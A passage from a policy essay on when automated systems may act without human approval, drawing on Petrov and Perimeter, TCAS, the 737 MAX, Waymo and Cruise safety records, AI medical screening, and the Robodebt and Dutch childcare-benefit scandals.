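On this evidence, models could help staff find options they have overlooked or argue against a favoured plan. Officials should give little weight to how a model ranks those options, and none to a single answer. If they consult a model, they should see how its answers vary over many runs and several phrasings of the question, including one without a deadline. This takes minutes, and most crises leave time for it, but one in which missiles may already be on their way does not.

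### What Petrov knew in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. The alarm reflected none of this. He was still not certain, and he broke procedure by relying on his own judgment.

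Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though the story is often told as if he had refused to. His superiors might also have concluded without him that the alarm was false. But a machine in his place would have reported an attack to leaders who had minutes to respond, during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. Engineers could have programmed the machine to distrust an attack with only five missiles, but only if they had thought of that beforehand.

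### The case for automatic retaliation

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes might be tempted to fire on an unconfirmed warning. If retaliation is certain even after those leaders are dead, the government can wait for confirmation, and an enemy has less reason to strike first. Automating the response could therefore make an accidental war less likely. Payne also cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

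The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation called Perimeter, which entered service around 1985. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would activate it during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, light and radiation sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would cross the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered a version without a crew and rejected it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but the public doesn't know whether it still needs a human crew.

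Perimeter was safer than automatic launch on warning in one respect. It waited for explosions, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. But it was weak as a deterrent because it was secret, and it could not discourage an attack by an enemy that had never heard of it.

In 2019 the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated nuclear response system for the United States, arguing that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond. But the United States already has submarines that can survive a first strike and retaliate days later, which provide most of the benefit of an automated system. The argument for automation is stronger for a country without such submarines.

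The delegation rule also applies differently to nuclear retaliation. When a ship's gun fires too late, sailors die whom it could have saved. Once deterrence has failed and warheads have landed, firing back mostly adds deaths in another country. Delay at that point therefore does little harm, while a mistaken launch could kill millions. Automating retaliation helps only if an enemy's belief in it prevents an attack, and no test can measure how much that belief deters. The benefit seems too uncertain to justify removing the last people who could notice that the sensors are wrong.

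### What leaders have promised

Governments have mostly accepted that conclusion in public. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that this decision needs human control, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Their statement was a political one, with no means of verification.

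In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained it. According to Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

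Even the written promise of 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and doesn't mention the warnings and assessments that lead up to it. A state could fully automate its early-warning centre, abolishing the post that Petrov held, and still keep the promise as long as a leader gave the final order.

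## Which civilian safety systems act without approval, and how did they earn it?

Airline pilots must obey a collision warning even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Driverless taxis operate in several American cities, and in some family doctors' offices a camera and its software decide whether a diabetic patient needs an eye specialist. Most of these systems had to build a track record before anyone let them act alone. The quality of those records varies widely, and some of the worst failures happened where a company skipped that step.

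### Why pilots obey the machine over the controller

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, sends a radio query about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. The system uses a series of replies to estimate how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. It first warns the pilots to look out for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it tells them to climb or descend, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft carry the system, they exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Some Airbus autopilots can now fly the manoeuvre, but pilots usually do it themselves. They should start within about five seconds, without asking anyone's permission.

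Airlines tested the collision-avoidance system TCAS for years before relying on it. In the early 1980s, Piedmont Airlines flew prototypes for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with the display hidden from the pilots, so engineers could see which warnings the system would have given and how many would have been a nuisance. A later trial let the pilots see the display. Congress made TCAS compulsory on large airliners after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986.

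Those trials tested the warnings but did not settle whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. At Überlingen in 2002, a Russian crew obeyed the controller's order to descend, which came seven seconds before TCAS issued an instruction to climb. Their airliner hit a cargo plane, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller, in Zurich, was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his own warning system.

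The Russian airline's manual treated the controller as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as a backup. German investigators found the international rules unclear as well. In 2003 the United Nations' aviation agency clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

A controller sees more of the surrounding traffic than TCAS detects, but her radar picture may be several seconds old, and it doesn't show the instructions TCAS has given either crew. The stronger reason for pilots to follow TCAS is that it coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft. A pilot who overrules it, even for a sensible reason, may fly into the path of another pilot who is obeying it. Blocking a true alarm can therefore make the threat worse, whereas in most cases that the delegation rule covers, it leaves the threat unchanged.

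The engineers also stopped assuming that pilots would always follow instructions. A later version of the software checks whether both aircraft are moving as instructed and can reverse the instructions if one is not. The system still gives only vertical instructions, gives none close to the ground, and can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

### How MCAS gained power without a record

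MCAS, the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had no comparable trial. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. When the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to bring it down. The first version needed two kinds of sensor reading before it acted, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second reading so that the system would also work at low speed. The aircraft had two vanes for measuring its angle to the airflow, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

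On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air jet gave readings about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, the jet's automatic flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and 189 people died. Another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motor MCAS used to move the tail's stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines jet with 157 people on board.

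Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also got the regulator's consent to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so its safety case relied on pilots to correct a system they had never heard of.

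After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the design, if left unchanged, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both vanes and shuts itself off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and a pilot can always overpower it by pulling on the controls. Pilots must also practise for it in a simulator.

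None of these limits needed new technology. The 737 had flown safely for decades, but those flights were no evidence that MCAS was safe, and tests of a weaker version of MCAS were poor evidence that the stronger version was safe.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo has the longest public record of any driverless-taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo. The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of fault:

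| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The pattern is plausible, because software that watches every direction at once should help most at junctions and least when another driver hits the car from behind.

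Waymo expands in steps. In a new city, its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then with no specialist and only employees as passengers. Waymo opened its Dallas service to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. It planned to test its cars without a driver on the city's freeways before carrying the public on them.

### How researchers build the human benchmark

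Nobody keeps a complete count of crashes by human drivers, so the benchmark is an estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police reports and official figures for miles driven in the areas where its taxis operate. They leave out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They don't make this correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off an airbag.

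Correcting for unreported crashes has a modest effect. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

The choice of area has a much larger effect. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Their human benchmark for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and comes to 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark is weighted towards the busy streets its taxis use and comes to 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Waymo's latest rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark but only about 47% below the IIHS benchmark.

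Teoh and two colleagues also handled unreported crashes differently. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the two studies used quite different methods and both show that these cars crash less than people do.

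About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This makes the injury figures look better, but not the 68% figure, which also counts crashes without injuries.

Critics also object to the average driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's record encouraging but wants cities to require a comparison with professional drivers. In July, Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* on an earlier comparison that put Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet. The calculation rested on three Waymo crashes, and the researchers soon retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo argues that no public data on taxi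 drivers are good enough for outsiders to check such a comparison.

The right standard depends on what Waymo's taxis replace. If their passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the average driver is a fair comparison. If they would have taken a taxi with a human driver, the city needs to know how Waymo compares with taxi drivers, which it doesn't yet know.

### What the crash figures leave out

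Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to show whether they are safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported in January that they had been in two in 127 million miles, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, noted that this is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But that average counts deaths, while Waymo's figure counts its cars' involvement in fatal crashes. Based on Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about every 45 million miles, or nearly three in 127 million. Neither comparison proves much. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, estimates that a clear answer would take about 2 billion miles, and Waymo's head of safety research agrees that the company doesn't have enough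 yet.

The total also mixes many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. If companies followed this literally, none would ever reach 2 billion miles. Waymo instead tests each major release in simulation and on the road, which is reasonable as long as somebody outside the company checks the results.

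Crash figures can miss dangerous errors, as a current investigation shows. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said its fix was fully in place. Waymo was also driving many more miles by then, so this doesn't prove that the fix was useless. The recall filing listed no collisions, so the crash figures don't include these errors, even though a child could have been crossing the road each time.

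Remote staff also contribute to the safety record by helping cars that get stuck. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of this help. Waymo points to an outside audit which found that its remote assistance met industry standards, but an audit of procedures doesn't show the public how often staff step in or how many crashes they prevent.

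Waymo's safety record is evidence only about its own cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate crash rates for its rivals' cars.

### How Cruise lost its permit

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, as it usually did after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet to the kerb. She survived with serious injuries.

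Pulling out of traffic is normally a sensible fallback, but it was dangerous here because the car had lost track of the pedestrian. A human driver would probably have stayed where they were. Engineers tend to test fallbacks less than ordinary driving because cars rarely use them, even though cars use them when something has already gone wrong.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened, because the video officials first saw ended before the dragging. General Motors closed the business in December 2024.

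The crash data could not have shown whether Cruise's cars were safe enough. Teoh and colleagues judged a Cruise car to be the main cause of 6 of the company's 41 driverless crashes that were serious enough to report, compared with 5 of 64 for Waymo. Without comparable mileage figures, these counts don't show whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. The regulator had to rely heavily on what Cruise told it, which it could no longer do after October.

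### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Cruise's fallback did harm, but the American trading firm Knight Capital had no effective fallback. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. On the eighth, the command meant to start the new program started an old one, which kept sending orders without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. The old program turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

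The firm's computers had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms. Once trading began, engineers looked for the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old program too.

Knight nominally had people on the loop, but they tried to find the fault before stopping the system, and the firm lost about $10 million each minute they looked. An automatic halt at a fixed limit on the firm's exposure would not have required anyone to understand the problem. Trading suits this kind of switch because halting for an hour costs little. A car on a busy road or an aircraft in the air has no equally safe way to stop.

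### A diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared IDx-DR, the first AI device it allowed to diagnose a disease without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers them to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

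The maker first ran a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care clinics, the setting where the device would be used. The researchers set the pass marks before the trial began. Experts at a separate centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's answers. The software caught 173 of the 198 patients who needed a referral and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The other 81 patients lacked usable results.

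The software therefore missed about one patient in eight. The regulator could accept this because the disease usually develops slowly, so another test a year later may still catch it in time. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye exam, and for them the alternative to the software is no test. The clearance covered only one camera model and only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

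### When AI supports the radiologist

The Swedish mammography trial is much larger, with about 106,000 women, but it tested a different arrangement. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in readings.

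Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra ones might never have harmed anyone. So the researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most scans, but it doesn't show what would happen without a radiologist, because at least one read every scan. The only decision the software made by itself was whether a scan got a second reader.

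### Loosening the checks in steps

A pilot program in Utah goes further than either of these by letting an AI issue new prescriptions. It began on 5 October 2026 and covers only acne, and the AI, from Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the AI's decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample.

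This is graduated approval, in which people loosen their checks on a system as it builds a track record. Piedmont's hidden display and Waymo's specialists follow the same idea. The major advantage of graduated approval is that the evidence comes from real use while someone can still prevent or limit harm.

How far the checks should loosen depends on how low an error rate the record supports. If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate is probably below 3%. After 500 clean cases, it is probably below 0.6%, or about one in 170. That limit is fairly reassuring for acne creams, whose most common side effect is irritated skin, but it would be alarming for insulin, where a badly wrong dose can kill. Reviewers would need about 30,000 clean cases to support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

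Those figures also assume that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, 500 cases with no detected errors show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. Reviewing cases afterward is even weaker as protection, because the patient may already have used the cream.

A weekly sample mainly helps physicians notice that something has changed, and with a small sample they notice slowly. Suppose they check 20 prescriptions a week, and a software update makes 1% of prescriptions wrong. Fewer than one in five weekly samples would contain an error. After every major update, it would be better to have physicians approve each prescription again, at least for a while. Boeing's changes to MCAS are the clearest argument for doing so. It would also help to decide, before the company has customers who expect instant service, which errors return the system to an earlier stage.

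### How much of this armies can copy

In *Killer Robots Beyond the Loop*, Rachel Bailey (2025), a Canadian lieutenant-colonel, treats driverless cars as a step towards military drones and points out that the technology that recognises traffic signs can also recognise targets. The components carry over, but much of the evidence that led people to trust civilian systems does not apply to military ones.

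Armed forces can set operating limits, and the ship's gun has tight ones, but they have less control over conditions than a taxi company that chooses its streets. In war, the enemy helps choose the place and conditions, and has every reason to pick those that the system handles badly. Civilian systems also depend on cooperation. TCAS works because other aircraft answer its queries. An enemy aircraft will stay silent or send false replies, and even a friendly one may fail to answer, as the Tornado did in 2003.

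Military systems get far less repetition in war than civilian systems get in daily use. Patriot had eleven engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while Waymo's cars cover more than half a million miles on an average day. Exercises can supply more cases, but the people playing the enemy have less at stake and may not think of the tricks a real enemy would use.

Comparing military software with human performance is also harder. When a driverless taxi or a human driver injures someone, the police usually file a report. After a military strike, often nobody establishes who died, regardless of whether a person or a machine chose the target. An army may therefore be unable to tell whether its software chooses targets better than its officers do, even after using both for years.

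Graduated approval is possible in principle, but war puts pressure on every stage. A unit whose radio links have just been jammed has a strong reason to let its drones attack without approval, even if it hasn't finished checking the previous hundred targets. Bailey suggests that even the legal definition of a lethal autonomous weapon may evolve from such improvisation "rather than deliberate policy decisions".

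Piedmont's method would transfer best to military systems. A navy could run a targeting system on a ship's ordinary patrols with the weapons disconnected, and record everything it would have fired at. The ship would meet thousands of airliners, fishing boats and friendly aircraft, so the navy would get a good estimate of the false-alarm rate in peacetime, at no risk to anyone. It would learn much less about how well the system detects a real attack, because the ship might go years without meeting one.

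## Why are automated decisions about a person's rights and benefits harder to justify?

A ship's gun may have to fire within seconds, but a benefit office usually has days or weeks to decide a claim, and banks and courts rarely have to decide faster. The person affected can also object, explain and produce evidence the machine never had. In the delegation rule, v is small because a reviewer seldom delays a rightful refusal until it is too late, so the best argument for letting a ship's gun fire without approval hardly applies. The remaining arguments for automation are that machines are cheaper and may be more accurate or consistent than officials, but their accuracy is unusually hard to check.

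### What counts as a correct decision

Deciding whether someone committed benefit fraud is partly a matter of judgment. Two honest officials may disagree about whether a mother who forgot to report a month's earnings committed fraud, whereas everyone agrees that something failed when two aircraft collide.

Organisations also see the results of only some of their decisions. Suppose a bank's program approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 35 of them default. The bank knows that 5% of the applicants it approved defaulted, but it can't tell from its records how many of the 300 it refused would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with bail, because they can't observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a hearing if released.

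Fraud checks can distort the record further. If officials check 10% of claims from one group and 1% from another group of the same size, they will find ten times as many mistakes in the first, even if both groups make mistakes equally often. A program trained on those totals will rate the first group as riskier and send more of its claims for checking.

Unlike airline passengers whose pilot climbs in response to a collision warning, a person who loses a benefit needs to know why, because she may have the one document that proves the decision wrong. Many lawyers and philosophers also hold that a government owes her reasons even when its decision is right, since it is using its power against her.

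### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme later known as Robodebt to pursue people for benefits it believed it had overpaid. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid her over a longer period, often a year. According to the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a program compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared. If she didn't explain a difference, or only confirmed the total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

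Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the program averages over all 26 fortnights to get A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (an illustrative rule), she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight she claimed. She owes nothing, but the program bills her for A$2,600 plus a 10% penalty.

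Officers had previously picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year and asked the recipient to explain, then the employer if necessary. From September 2016, the scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in trials the year before, so the department could have foreseen that it would average the incomes of most of the others. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of people in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging.

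The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, officers had to establish that a debt existed, and they had legal powers to get records from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would reply online. Its debt notices gave no explanation, so people couldn't tell whether a debt was wrong (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2023).

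The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase, according to a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023), although recipients could correct the figures and the department still employed compliance officers. A whistleblower cited in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* said officers were not allowed to compare the results with evidence that people had already supplied. Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and false debts improved both figures.

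Outside checks did little better. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme, and other recipients never heard of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish such decisions.

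The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, or A$3,800 each on average, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, while the budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and knew of recipients who had died by suicide.

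### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the exact amount later. For years it made parents repay a whole year's benefit for small mistakes, such as a missing signature or being unable to prove they had paid their share of the fees. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority treated some of them as fraudsters and refused to let them pay in instalments. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

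Families lost their homes and savings, and some broke up. Statistics Netherlands found that child-protection services had placed more than 1,000 children of affected parents in care between 2015 and 2020. A later study by the same office did not find that the scandal had made removal more likely for these families than for comparable ones, so the figure is not a count of children removed because of the scandal.

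From 2013, a model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, although entitlement depended on lawful residence, not citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection regulator ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the authority €2.75 million.

The model sent the highest-scoring applications to an official, who reviewed them by hand and decided whether to refuse them. But in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that a file is risky will probably look for something wrong with it, and under the all-or-nothing rule almost any small mistake was enough for a refusal.

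The model was only one cause of the scandal. Without it, the authority would still have ruined families, though not always the same ones. Officials also picked targets themselves, in some cases pursuing every parent who used a particular childminding agency. The all-or-nothing reading of the law was a human choice too, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

Appeals failed in both Australia and the Netherlands, for different reasons. The Australian tribunal got the law right but the department carried on anyway, while the Dutch courts endorsed the authority's mistake. Appeals are better at correcting an error in one case than a bad rule that affects thousands of people, most of whom never appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the government explain in plain language how automated decisions work, give people a clear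 path to review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. An expert could have found Robodebt's main fault in an afternoon by comparing its averaging formula with the Social Security Act.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must also include suitable safeguards.

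The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) partly closed the token reviewer loophole in its first ruling on the article, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data it held, the agency gave her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

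The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score. The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for reasons, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

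The CJEU set no figure for how much reliance is too much, so it is unclear whether a bank that overrules the score in one case out of ten relies on it too heavily. Staff who follow the score almost every time may be careless, or the score may nearly always be right. The applicant needs reasons either way, and that is enough to justify the ruling.

In 2025 the CJEU clarified what those reasons must contain, in a case about a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company responsible for the score must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the customer can understand, and a formula alone is not enough. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

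An officer who approves targets recommended by software is in a similar position to the bank, since she may not know why a name or building is on the list. If officers really spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suspects, then under the reasoning in SCHUFA, Lavender's output would count as the decision. This is only an analogy, because the GDPR does not govern military targeting. But a person on a target list can't ask for an explanation or contest the result before a strike, so there is even more reason in war to look beyond the formal approval to how the decision was actually made.

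Under Article 22, a legislature can still authorise automatic refusals, and people who want a human to review the decision may have to ask. Robodebt shows that this safeguard may do little for people who have moved house, can't follow the letter or don't know that anything is wrong.

### Officials are inconsistent too

Human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. No reading of the law can justify both rates. Claimants also wait for months because officials are slow, and some run out of money.

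The best-known evidence that an algorithm could make better decisions than judges comes from bail in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following a program's risk predictions could have cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, they relied on differences between strict and lenient judges. The estimate comes from a simulation, and judges may have aims that the program left out, such as keeping a parent with a child. Still, a gain of that size would spare thousands of people from jail, and critics of automation should take that benefit into account.

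In a passage quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the royal commission said that automated systems can improve the "consistency, accuracy and transparency" of government decisions. But consistency is a benefit only if the rule is right. Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone, whereas some officers working by themselves would have phoned the employer.

### Granting by machine, refusing by person

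A rule that lets software approve clear claims by itself, but allows only a person to refuse one, would keep much of the benefit of automation. German law already has a version of this rule for insurers, which may decide a claim entirely by machine if they grant what the customer asked for. Canada's immigration department uses software to determine that some routine visa applicants meet the eligibility criteria, but leaves every refusal to an officer.

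The rule makes sense because a person who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent, while wrongly granting one costs the public some money. People also rarely need reasons for a decision in their favour. Automatic approval gives staff more time for harder cases. Staff who spend half an hour on each of 10,000 claims need 5,000 hours. If software approves 7,000 of those claims, the same staff can spend 100 minutes on each of the rest. An agency that cuts its staff instead loses this advantage.

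The Dutch system, however, already came close to following the rule, since officials reviewed the applications that the model considered risky. Having an official decide on refusals is a safeguard only if she bases her decision on the evidence and can explain it without mentioning the score. Hiding the score from her would help, though she will still guess something from the fact that the software didn't approve the application.

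The Dutch and Australian scandals were mainly about governments demanding back money they had already paid. A rule that covers only new applications would therefore have missed most of the harm, and might add to it if careless automatic approvals turn into debts. "Refusal" has to include stopping a payment, reducing it, recovering it or adding a penalty. When an honest claimant received too much because of the agency's mistake, the agency should usually bear the loss.

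Generous approval also attracts fraud. During the pandemic, American states paid unemployment benefits quickly and with fewer checks than usual, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion went to fraud. An agency can limit fraud by verifying identities before it pays and having people audit a random sample of approvals. Random selection also avoids the distortion from checking some groups more than others.

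The rule does not work when one person's gain is another's loss. If software gives a flat to one family on a waiting list, it in effect refuses the next family. Releasing a defendant may endanger someone else. And if the software recognises straightforward claims more easily when claimants have steady jobs and tidy records, everyone else waits longer, even though the software has not refused them anything. An agency should therefore publish waiting times and refusal rates for different groups, including for the claims that people decide.

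## Who answers when an autonomous system does harm?

Arguments about who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm often go wrong by treating blame, compensation and explanation as one thing. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but after a death, which can't be reversed, the victim's family may want to see a guilty person punished, to receive compensation, or to find out what happened. If a drunk driver kills someone, he may go to prison, his insurer may compensate the family, and the police may set out the facts in court. If a machine made the fatal choice, the family may get only some of this.

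### The argument that nobody is responsible

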